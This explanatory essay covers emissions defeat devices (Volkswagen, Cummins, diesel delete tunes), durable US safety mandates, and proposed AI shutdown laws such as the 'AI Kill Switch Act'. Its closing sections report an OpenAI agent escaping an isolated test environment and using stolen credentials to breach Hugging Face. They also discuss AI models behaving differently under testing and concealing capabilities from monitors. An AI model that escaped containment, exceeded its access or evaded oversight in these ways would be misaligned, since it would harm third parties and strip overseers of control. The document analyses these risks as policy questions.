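Printer companies have little to gain from helping people make guns, but a car maker can gain a good deal by weakening the equipment that cleans a car's exhaust. The equipment costs money and can use extra fuel, and buyers can't tell whether it is working.

In the 1970s many American drivers defeated an early emissions control by putting leaded petrol in cars that needed unleaded. Volkswagen later sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that ran the exhaust controls fully only during official tests. Many owners of American diesel pickups have had the emissions controls removed, and in January 2026 the US government stopped bringing criminal charges over such tampering.

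### A narrower fuel inlet

From the 1975 model year, most new American cars had a catalytic converter, which turns carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in the exhaust into less harmful gases. Lead ruins the converter, and most petrol still contained lead. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore made larger filling stations sell unleaded petrol, through a nozzle just over 2 mm narrower than the one for leaded. Cars with converters had to have a restrictor in the fuel inlet that admitted only the narrower nozzle.

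The restrictor was cheap, had no electronics to fail and did not hinder anyone buying the right fuel. But a driver could widen the opening with hand tools or pour leaded petrol through a funnel, and leaded petrol was a few cents a gallon cheaper. *Vehicle misfueling in California* found that price, engine performance and trouble finding unleaded were the main motives, and that drivers usually got round the restrictor by altering it or the filler neck. In EPA tests, the damage from a single tank of leaded petrol tripled a car's emissions of unburnt fuel, on average, and doubled its carbon monoxide.

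Estimates of how many people did this vary widely. *Vehicle Misfueling in California During 1979* (1980) put the rate at about 1.6% of cars with converters, almost all of them at self-service pumps. *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (1980) reports that EPA inspectors, who examined the cars themselves, found at least one emissions control removed or disabled in 18% of 2,499 vehicles. A later survey of 4,426 vehicles in 14 cities found obvious tampering in 22% and leaded petrol in 14% of vehicles that needed unleaded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (1985).

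The gap between 1.6% and 14% probably has several causes. California may not have been typical, and drivers may behave better when someone is watching them refuel. The cars had also aged by the time of the later survey. *Patterns of Vehicle Misfueling in 1981 and 1982* (1984), based on fuel diaries from 5,000 families, called the problem widespread because cars with converters were growing older and more numerous. If emissions of unburnt fuel tripled in 14% of cars, the total across all cars would be 28% higher than if everyone had used the right petrol.

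*EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that active enforcement against these individual drivers would need a large staff and would probably be impractical for the federal government.

In 1985 and 1986 the EPA cut the permitted amount of lead in leaded petrol by about 90%. Lead had been a cheap way to improve petrol, so the cut removed most of the price advantage that had tempted drivers to use leaded, and filling stations gradually stopped selling it. The law banned it for road vehicles from the start of 1996. The EPA kept the restrictor anyway, partly because some nozzles that capture petrol vapour had come to rely on its shape. The restrictor had always been good at preventing mistakes, but it could not stop people who wanted the cheaper fuel while leaded was still on sale.

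### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Before a maker can sell a car in the United States, the model has to pass a laboratory emissions test. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Every maker knows the schedule, which makes the test fair and repeatable but also easy for the car's computer to recognise.

Volkswagen's software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect emissions tests. During a test on rollers, the car speeds up and slows down for many minutes while the steering wheel hardly moves, which almost never happens on a road. If the readings matched a test, the engine computer ran the emissions controls fully, and otherwise it made them less effective. Such software is a defeat device, a part or program that reduces a required control's effect in normal use.

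The controls were there to reduce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Volkswagen used two kinds:

- **A trap** stores NOx on a catalyst. The engine has to burn extra fuel from time to time to clean the trap.
- **Selective catalytic reduction** injects a urea solution, sold as diesel exhaust fluid, into the exhaust. This converts NOx into nitrogen and water but gradually empties a tank that someone has to refill.

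Running either system less on the road saved the owner fuel or fluid. Volkswagen could advertise an economical, low-maintenance car, while people near the road breathed the extra NOx. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving.

DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted to using test-only settings in three generations of engine, including the 2015 models, even though those had better catalytic equipment.

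### Three diesels on the road

The discovery started with research in Europe, where scientists at the European Commission's research centre had driven diesel cars fitted with portable instruments and found that they exceeded the NOx limits by an average of four to seven times. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how diesels performed in the United States, where the limits were stricter. According to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

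Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, checked three diesel cars for faults and then tested their emissions. With a portable analyser connected to the exhaust, they drove five routes in California: a motorway into Los Angeles, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a hilly road towards Mount Baldy. They also drove one car almost 4,000 km between California and Washington State. California's own laboratory tested two of the cars on rollers. The limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

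| Car | NOx control | In the laboratory | On the five routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | Trap | 0.022 g/km, half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Vehicle B | Urea injection | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Vehicle C | Urea injection | No result in the report | Within the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route |

Vehicle A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as it had in the laboratory. Vehicle B averaged six times the limit on its long trip. Cold engines, a common cause of high emissions, could not explain these results because the team started the road tests with warm engines.

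But the results did not prove that anyone had cheated, because exhaust controls work less well in some conditions. Vehicle B met the limit at a steady speed on flat motorway, and even Vehicle C, which did well elsewhere, failed badly in the hills. Thompson and colleagues made no accusation, kept the makers anonymous and warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. The university later confirmed, in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), that the two worst were Volkswagens.

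When California's air regulator investigated, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled its cars in December 2014 to update their software. The regulator tested them again and still found too much NOx. The EPA and California then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until it explained the excess emissions, and in September 2015 the company admitted cheating. The refusal worked because Volkswagen needed approval to sell the new cars.

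Volkswagen's cheating covered seven model years, from 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. American regulators required on-road checks for heavy trucks but not for cars. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the West Virginia team that discovered the cheating, says that "serendipity played a major role". With a slightly smaller grant or a different choice of cars, the team might have missed it.

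### What cheating cost

Almost 600,000 of the cars were in the United States. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion there, mostly on buying cars back and compensating owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. Together these come to more than $30,000 for each of these cars. Two of the company's employees went to prison in the United States.

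An earlier case cost the companies much less. In 1998 seven makers of heavy truck engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled claims that they had put defeat devices in about 1.3 million engines. The software detected long periods of steady motorway driving, which the laboratory test did not include, and changed the timing of the fuel injection. This saved fuel but produced much more NOx. The makers paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, about $64 per engine, although they also had to spend far more developing cleaner engines.

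That settlement led to emissions limits for trucks in ordinary driving and paid for portable analysers that West Virginia University developed to check compliance. The United States therefore had evidence that makers would exploit a laboratory test and the equipment to catch them, but for years it applied neither to cars.

The size of the penalty determines how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Suppose cheating is worth $300 per vehicle to a maker. With a penalty of $64 per engine, cheating would pay even if the maker were certain to be caught. With a penalty of $30,000, it would pay only if the chance of being caught were below 1%. But this calculation treats a company as a single person who expects to still be there when the fine is due. An engineer with a deadline, or a manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales, may worry much less about a fine seven years away.

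This may help explain why the problem continued. According to EPA, more than 630,000 Ram pickups from model years 2013 to 2019 had Cummins engines with defeat devices that helped them pass the standard tests. Cummins had been one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlement, and the last of these trucks came out several years after Volkswagen's confession. Without admitting wrongdoing, Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion, a record penalty under the Clean Air Act. EPA also required it to repair at least 85% of the trucks within three years.

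### Who wants the control to work

Carmakers had no reason to defeat the fuel restrictor. The part cost very little, and a maker that had to guarantee its catalytic converters would want to keep lead out of them. Only drivers gained from bypassing the restrictor, so regulators could trust makers to install it properly and focus on drivers instead.

NOx controls on a diesel are different because the maker pays for them in several ways. Thiruvengadam describes the task as balancing emissions against engine cost, running costs and the risk of warranty claims. Software can shift that balance at almost no cost. Customers are unlikely to complain, because their cars use less fuel or need less attention. A regulator therefore cannot rely on the maker's own tests, or on the market, to reveal a defeat device.

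Competition makes the problem worse. If one company cheats successfully, its cars look cheaper and more efficient than those of honest rivals, whose staff then have to explain to their managers why they can't match the cheater's results. Good enforcement therefore protects honest makers as well as the public.

A constraint can move from one group to the other. Hauliers, for instance, would lose their reason to keep speed limiters working if faster deliveries earned them more than the limiters saved them on fuel. Regulators can also change the incentive, for example by requiring makers to buy back every car whose emissions controls fail on the road, which gives makers a strong interest in controls that work there.

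### Testing outside the laboratory

Europe responded mainly by measuring cars' emissions on public roads. The European Commission had started work on this before the scandal, because its own researchers had shown that emissions on the road did not fall as much as the laboratory limits did. ICCT (2014) collected results from 15 modern diesels over 97 trips and 6,400 km. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the latest European limit for NOx.

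The EU has required new car models since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019, to pass a drive of about an hour and a half in ordinary traffic with a portable analyser attached. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on this drive, and later 1.43 times, to allow for the difficulty of measuring on the road. The EU has since tightened the allowance again.

A car that only just met the first of these allowances would emit 70% less NOx than the average car in the ICCT's sample, and one at 1.43 times the limit would emit 80% less. Roadside measurements in European cities show that diesels approved under the new test emit far less than earlier ones. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement the test caused, because the scandal also made makers more careful. The air improved partly because people bought fewer diesels, which fell from about half of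 new cars sold in the EU in 2015 to roughly a tenth a decade later.

A road test is harder for a car's software to detect than a laboratory test because traffic, hills and weather change from one drive to the next. But the rules limit the temperature, altitude and style of driving, so a maker could still design a car to keep emissions low only within those limits. A road test can also measure the wrong thing, as the approval test for speed assistance does.

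The EPA relied more on surprise. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that within days of accusing Volkswagen, the agency told all makers it would add tests designed to find defeat devices. A maker cannot easily program software to cheat on a test whose details it does not know, which also matters for AI models that behave differently when tested. The West Virginia team later compared laboratory and road results for five Fiat Chrysler diesels, as Besch, Chalagalla and Carder describe in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*. Fiat Chrysler settled its own defeat-device case in 2019.

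### Pickups with the controls removed

Even if a maker is honest, an owner can disable the emissions controls. Some owners of diesel pickups buy "delete tunes", files that reprogram the engine computer so that the truck runs normally without its exhaust controls and the dashboard warning light stays off. A mechanic can then replace the filter and catalyst with a hollow pipe.

EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) reports that some owners tamper with emissions controls to avoid the cost and delay of maintaining them, while others want more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck. The agency estimated from its investigations that owners had completely removed the controls from more than 550,000 large pickups in about a decade. Over their lifetimes, these trucks would emit 570,000 tons of extra NOx, equivalent to adding 9 million trucks with working controls to the road.

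The EPA based the number mainly on sales records from 26 companies and counted each tune sold as one truck. This was reasonable because the sellers' own copy protection tied each file to one vehicle at a time. The estimate leaves out sellers the agency had not investigated and trucks with only some of their controls disabled, so the real total is probably higher. The EPA stressed that its figure was not an estimate of tampering nationwide.

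The altered trucks made up about 15% of the diesel pickups originally sold with emissions controls, which implies a fleet of about 3.7 million. If their extra pollution equalled that of 9 million unaltered trucks, the fleet emitted about three and a half times as much NOx as it would have without tampering. The controls still achieved about 85% of their potential reduction, because 85% of the trucks kept them. But working controls remove so much NOx that the altered trucks produced about three-quarters of the fleet's remaining NOx.

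Finding half a million owners would be as impractical as the auditors thought in 1979, so the EPA pursued the much smaller number of people who made and sold the defeat devices. In the few years to late 2020, it resolved more than 70 civil cases involving over a million devices. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) reports that a single North Carolina man, Aaron Rudolf, was connected to the sale or installation of more than 250,000.

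### From prosecution to pardons

The federal drive against tampering began during Donald Trump's first term, but his second administration has largely reversed it. In January 2026 the Justice Department stopped bringing criminal charges for tampering with the systems that monitor a vehicle's emissions controls, and told prosecutors to drop pending cases. On 3 July Trump pardoned nine people convicted of tampering, including Rudolf, and described their crimes as "fixing their car". In December he pardoned nine more people and a company that one of them owned. The owner said the company had tuned more than 175,000 vehicles (Lockridge, 2026, *Trump Issues More Diesel Emissions Pardons*).

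Some of those convicted say they were helping people who could not afford repairs. This deserves some sympathy, because a broken exhaust system can put a small haulier out of work for days. The defence is weaker for large sellers. One business took in $4.3 million in two years by remotely disabling monitoring software for up to $4,500 a truck (Reichley, 2026, *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*).

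Tampering remains illegal, and the government can still seek civil penalties. A public health official quoted by Reichley points out that prosecutors have discretion over which cases to bring, so a later president could reverse the policy without changing any rules. But the trucks altered in the meantime would stay on the road.

In July 2026 the EPA also proposed eliminating an interlock that deters neglect. When a modern diesel truck runs out of exhaust fluid, or its system detects a fault, the interlock reduces the engine's power until someone fixes the problem. A faulty sensor can therefore slow a truck even when its fluid tank is full. The proposal is part of a package that the agency said would save truckers $12 billion (Guthrie, 2026, *EPA unveils proposal to save truckers $12B, eliminate DEF deratements entirely*). The numerical limits on NOx would stay the same (Guillén and Anchondo,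 2026, *EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule*).

Environmental groups object that an emissions limit does little to cut pollution if trucks run just as well without the fluid needed to meet it. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) estimates that a truck without the fluid may emit up to 100 times as much NOx. It also estimates that if only 2% of heavy vehicles ran without it, NOx from all heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 could rise by as much as 38%, and the increase would cause at least 16,200 early deaths. The 2% is an assumption, and nobody knows how many owners would stop buying the fluid.

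False alarms also push some owners towards removing the controls, so a gentler interlock might reduce tampering. But the EPA could give drivers with faulty sensors more time to reach a workshop and still cut power to trucks with empty tanks. In *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*, Clark (2026) reported in mid-November that the agency had still not made a final decision.

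## Built-in safeguards that worked and lasted

A collection of well-known mandates will contain too many failures, because a safeguard that bothers hardly anyone gets little attention. Truckers who resent an exhaust control, by contrast, complain to Congress or pay someone to remove it. Five American mandates help correct that bias: refrigerator doors that open from inside, child-resistant medicine caps, a mower control that stops the blade, electronic stability control in cars, and locks that disable stolen phones. All five are still in force, though the evidence that they reduced harm is much better for some than for others.

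### Refrigerator doors

Older refrigerators had a mechanical latch that opened only from outside. A child who climbed in while playing could not get out, and the seal and insulation kept air out and muffled any cries. According to the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, the industry first received requests to add an inside release, and Congress then held several hearings on requiring one. The laboratory treated escape as a problem of child behaviour as well as engineering, because a release is useless if a frightened three-year-old can't work it.

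The law of August 1956, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibition against transportation of refrigerators without safety devices* (2018), bans shipping a household refrigerator across state lines unless its door can be opened from inside. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) applies this from 30 October 1958 and requires that a trapped child need "little or no further effort" once the latch releases. Makers could comply by replacing the latch with a magnetic strip in the door seal. UL Standards & Engagement's *Standards Matter* describes a test in which the door must open when 15 pounds of force pushes on the inside near the top, near the bottom or midway between. A trapped child can therefore push or kick the door open without finding a handle.

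The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission still counted eight children's deaths in 1983, 25 years after the rule took effect, which it blamed on old refrigerators with latches. Six of the eight children had died in pairs. Refrigerators are most dangerous after their owners throw them out, so children kept dying in old ones long after most kitchens had a newer model.

The deaths occurred in old refrigerators, which suggests that the new doors work. But this doesn't show how many lives the law saved, because some makers might have switched to magnets anyway, and some owners took the doors off before dumping a refrigerator. The law covers only household refrigerators. CPSC has reported similar deaths, mostly of children aged four to seven, in clothes dryers, picnic coolers and the ice boxes of campers.

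### Medicine caps

The usual child-resistant cap opens only if the user presses it down while turning it. Global Health NOW's *Tamper resistant cap* dates the design to about the time Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970. The Act requires packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open within a reasonable time, but not difficult for normal adults. It covers most oral prescription drugs and many household chemicals, according to CPSC's *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005).

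Healthcare Packaging's *Packaging's role in poison prevention* reports that child poisoning deaths fell from 450 a year in the 1960s to about 30. Child-resistant caps don't explain the whole decline, because fewer children were dying in accidents of every kind. Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, therefore compiled annual death rates for under-fives from 1964 to 1992 and used a regression to separate the effect of the caps from other trends.

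CPSC analysed deaths from prescription drugs and aspirin, allowing for the general fall in accidental deaths and for changes in how much medicine people bought. It estimated that the packaging prevented up to 1.27 deaths from prescription medicines and up to 0.88 from aspirin per million children under five each year. With about 17 million children under five in the country, that is up to about 37 deaths a year, or 730 over two decades. Global Health NOW gives a figure of 900.

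So the measured effect is less than a tenth of the fall from 450 to 30, although it leaves out household chemicals. The estimate is also less certain than one from a trial, because the requirement was national and there was no comparison group of American children without the caps. It therefore depends on how well the regression accounted for everything else that changed in those years.

Adults often undo the protection. In 18% of the poisoning incidents described by CDC, the national public health agency, someone had failed to close the cap properly, and in 25% someone had moved the medicine to another container. Other adults kept pills loose. Almost a third of the prescription drugs that young children swallow belong to someone outside the immediate family, often a grandparent, according to CPSC's *Use Child Resistant Containers*. Older people are more likely to struggle with the cap and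 to keep their pills in a weekly box. The Act also lets a patient or doctor ask the pharmacist for ordinary packaging.

### The mower control

A walk-behind mower has a bar or lever on the handle that the user must hold for the blade to turn. When the user lets go, a brake must stop the blade within three seconds. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Walk-behind rotary power mower controls* (2026) contains this requirement, which has applied to new mowers since 30 June 1982. The mower doesn't have to detect a hand or foot near the blade, because a person holding the handle can't easily reach the blade and walking round to it takes a moment.

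CPSC's *Vote For Safety Standard for Walk Behind Power Lawn Mowers*, from 1979, put blade injuries at 77,000 a year and noted that the technology to prevent most of them already existed. According to the findings behind the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), it would prevent or lessen about 60,000 injuries a year. By the same estimates, if every mower had complied in 1977, there would have been 6,800 fewer finger amputations and 1,500 fewer toe amputations.

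These are forecasts. The rule has lasted more than forty years, but public evidence of how much it achieved is poor. The CPSC reports that from 2013 to 2015, emergency rooms treated an average of 35,000 people a year for walk-behind mower injuries of every kind. If the two figures counted the same sort of treatment, blade injuries would have fallen by more than half. But they may count different sorts, and Americans may also have changed how often they use this kind of mower.

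A user can also easily defeat the bar by tying it to the handle with cord. On mowers where releasing the bar also stops the engine, users have some reason to do this, because otherwise they have to restart the engine after emptying the grass bag. It is unclear how many people do this.

### Stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) helps a driver who is starting to skid. A sensor on the steering column measures how far the driver has turned the wheel, and from that and the car's speed a computer calculates how fast the car should be rotating. Another sensor measures how fast it really is rotating. If the two disagree, the computer brakes individual wheels:

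- If the car turns too little and ploughs straight on, braking the inside rear wheel pulls the nose into the bend.
- If the car turns too much and the tail swings out, braking the outside front wheel pulls it straight.

The computer can also cut engine power. Often the driver doesn't notice that anything has happened.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* required ESC in all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds from September 2011. The best recent study is Webb's *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (2025). Webb took models that had switched from no ESC to standard ESC without other safety changes, and compared versions from before and after the switch in a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015.

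Crashes that began with a single vehicle rolling over made up 1.2% of the total for vehicles without ESC and 0.5% for those with it. After adjusting for speed and type of vehicle, Webb found that ESC reduced the risk of such a crash by 47.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 16% to 67%, and Webb had to leave out about half the vehicles because their speed wasn't recorded. The vehicles without ESC were also older versions, so their condition and drivers may have differed. But ESC prevents some of the other crashes that Webb used for comparison, which would make it look less effective than it is.

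Webb stresses that the study evaluates the technology, not the rule. The difference matters because carmakers, especially luxury brands, had started fitting ESC well before the law required it. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2008–2010* (2012) credited ESC with saving 634 lives in 2008 and 863 in 2010, all before the final deadline. If 80% of new cars would have had ESC without a law, the law is responsible for only a fifth of the lives that ESC saves in those cars. The law probably helped buyers of cheap models most, because those models might have gone without ESC for longer.

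The totals are also less certain than they look. IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* (2016) reports that NHTSA later cut its estimate of lives saved in 2010 to 682, and estimated 1,580 for 2014 and 4,100 for 2010 to 2014. A subsequent NHTSA note gives more than 7,000 for 2011 to 2015. Moving the period by one year can't explain such a large gap, so much of it must come from revised assumptions. Both sets of figures still show large benefits, which should grow as older cars leave the road.

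Drivers can turn electronic stability control (ESC) off in many cars, but few have a reason to, and it comes back on at the next start, as speed assistance does in Europe. A bigger limitation is that brakes can't create grip, so a car that enters a bend much too fast will still leave the road.

### Phone locks

A phone lock ties a handset to its owner's account. If a thief erases an iPhone to sell it as new, the phone contacts Apple's servers during set-up and won't work without the owner's password. In 2014 Minnesota and then California passed laws requiring such locks. California's law covered phones made from July 2015 and required the lock to be on by default (Kopytoff, *Smartphone thieves meet California's kill switch*, 2014). Owners may switch it off (Morgan Lewis, *California's new kill switch law targets smartphone thieves*, 2014). Manufacturers applied California's rule nationwide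 (FindLaw, *Smartphone kill switch is here and already reducing theft*).

Smartphone thefts fell sharply before California's requirement took effect in summer 2015, so the law was not the direct cause. *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (Consumer Reports, 2015) reports national survey estimates of 3.1 million phones stolen in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, though the two surveys used slightly different methods. Apple had offered its lock as an option in 2013 and turned it on by default in September 2014, according to eWeek. The coming requirement may have led Apple to act sooner, since California's governor had signed the bill in August.

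In the months after Apple introduced Activation Lock, iPhone thefts in San Francisco fell by 38%, while robberies of Samsung phones, which did not yet have a similar lock, rose by 12%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can 'kill switch' laws stop the rise in phone theft?*. A general fall in street crime would have affected both brands. But 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* reports that iPhone thefts fell by only 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin, and rose by 32% in Seattle. San Francisco later reported half as many smartphone robberies in 2016 as in 2013 (ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law*, 2017), but this before-and-after count does not separate the lock's effect from other causes. The lock probably deterred some theft, but nobody has established how much.

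Thieves also adapted by selling locked phones for parts, and some watched a victim type the passcode before snatching the phone, so that they could turn the protection off. In 2023 Apple added an optional setting that requires the owner's face or fingerprint for sensitive changes, and in 2026 it turned the setting on by default for everyone, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026). The setting has caused false alarms. A user quoted by mjtsai in *Stolen Device Protection May Protect You From Accessing Your Own Device* was at home when the phone classified its location as unfamiliar.

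Others used illicit software to reset stolen iPhones for sale abroad. Police told the UK Parliament that about 80% of the phones reported stolen to them were Apple devices and that about 75% of stolen phones left the country. Apple used data from London's police to identify and block the software, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) reports that reactivations fell by 60%.

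London recorded 39,793 phone thefts and robberies from January to August 2026, 19% fewer than a year earlier, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). Apple's efforts don't account for the whole fall, because offences had already fallen by 12% in 2025 and the police were chasing thieves with drones and fast electric bikes. Criminals increasingly contact victims while posing as a trusted organisation to trick them into giving up their passwords. The police want the British government to consider legislation to ensure that manufacturers keep up their efforts.

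### What the five have in common

These mandates might have lasted because their safeguards place little burden on users in normal use, act only in dangerous situations, benefit the people they constrain, and give makers no reason to evade them.

| Safeguard | Little cost in normal use | Acts only in danger | Benefits the person constrained | Makers have no reason to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
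| Refrigerator door | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medicine cap | A little effort each time | No | No, it protects a child | Yes |
| Mower control | Some | No, it acts at every release | Yes | Mostly |
| Stability control | Yes | Nearly always | Yes | Yes |
| Phone lock | Yes, apart from lockouts | Nearly always | No, it stops a thief | Mostly |

Only the refrigerator door and stability control have all four features, so a mandate can last without having every one. Having all four may still be enough, since each of the failures described earlier lacked at least one. The seat-belt interlock acted on every trip, and Volkswagen sold cars by weakening its exhaust controls. But this is weak support, because the list of features came from looking at mandates that lasted. A fair test would need a sample of mandates chosen without knowing how they turned out.

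The last column has the fewest exceptions. A refrigerator maker gains nothing from a door that traps children, and any inspector can check the door by pushing it. But a company with no reason to evade a safeguard may still not want to provide it. Refrigerator makers received requests for an inside release before Congress acted, and San Francisco's district attorney complained that the phone industry had been slow to protect its customers.

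The child-resistant medicine cap fits the list of features least well. Like the belt interlock, it requires adults to do something every time they use it, usually when no child is near. But pressing down on a cap takes a second, and people who find it too hard can ask for another kind. The small effort and easy exemption seem to have made up for the features it lacks, although the exemption leaves some pills where a grandchild can get at them.

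The phone lock is a different kind of exception because people make money by defeating it. Owners want the lock to hold, so there is no public pressure to repeal the requirement, but a thief has the phone and can sell it to people with better tools. Apple was still closing gaps in its lock thirteen years after introducing it, while a magnetic refrigerator door from 1958 needs no updates to let a child out.

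## Shutdown controls and labels required of AI systems

Opponents of drunk-driving sensors call them a "kill switch", but in AI the phrase is used by supporters, who want officials to be able to order a shutdown. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, and California's governor published proposals for a similar power in November, but neither is law. Rules on labelling AI output have already taken effect in China, in September 2025, and in the EU and California, in August 2026.

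### What has to stop

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs its models on servers that it owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can quickly block those requests by closing the entry point or cancelling a customer's access key. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

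Agents are harder to stop. An agent is a program that gives a model a goal, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result to the model and repeats. Cutting off the model stalls this loop, but the last command may still be running, and a script the agent scheduled for tomorrow will run anyway. The operator therefore needs a list of running agents and a way to end whatever they have started.

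Agents also hold credentials, the passwords and access keys that let them into other systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. The product can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the agent's credentials. But an operator can block only the credentials it manages. If an agent has stolen a password to another company's server, that company has to cancel the password.

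Finally, copies of the model may exist elsewhere. A developer can tell a cloud partner to switch off its copy, but has no control over copies that others have stolen or, with an open-weight model, lawfully downloaded. Proposals for chips that need a licence to run are partly meant to fill this gap.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, covers companies that meet three conditions. A company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It must offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar. It must also have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

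The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days to write rules for these companies. The companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill doesn't define "shut down", so DHS would have to decide whether it includes stopping agents on customers' machines. DHS would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

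Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident":

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

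A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. If DHS determined that one had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and notify users. It could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If DHS did not respond for five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

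Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, one day's fine at the higher rate would equal about fifteen days' revenue from the system. A company earning $50 billion a year from its system would take in about $137 million a day and keep 85% of that after paying the fine. Such a company would probably care more about the threat of a court order, which the attorney general could seek, than about the fine.

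The bill also would not require anyone to test the controls before an order was issued, though DHS would have to verify that the company had obeyed it. A violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a shutdown control that failed in an emergency, provided the company repaired it three weeks later.

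In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu of California, wants Congress to pass it before this session ends. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more ambitious rival proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One would do this by requiring a licence before release.

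### The breach that may fall outside the bill

On 21 July, two days before Congressman Ted Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI announced that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. The agent had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) uses the episode as its main argument for the bill.

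Yet the law might not have applied. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that this breach began inside a test. The bill also covers only systems offered to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

Both points are arguable. The bill says that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, happens in a "controlled environment", and another company's servers hardly fit that description. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the whole episode was part of an evaluation. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined an unreleased model with OpenAI's GPT, so part of it may already have been on sale.

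Lieu's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, which may explain the poor fit. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because developers deliberately provoke their models in tests and might do so less if they had to report every bad result to the government. Congress could keep the exclusion for tests but have it stop applying as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test, so that the bill would cover escapes.

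The revenue condition may leave another gap. If each new model counts as a separate system, it has no revenue from the previous year, so the law would not cover it in its first months, when its developer knows least about how it behaves. DHS would have to update the definitions every year and could close this gap then.

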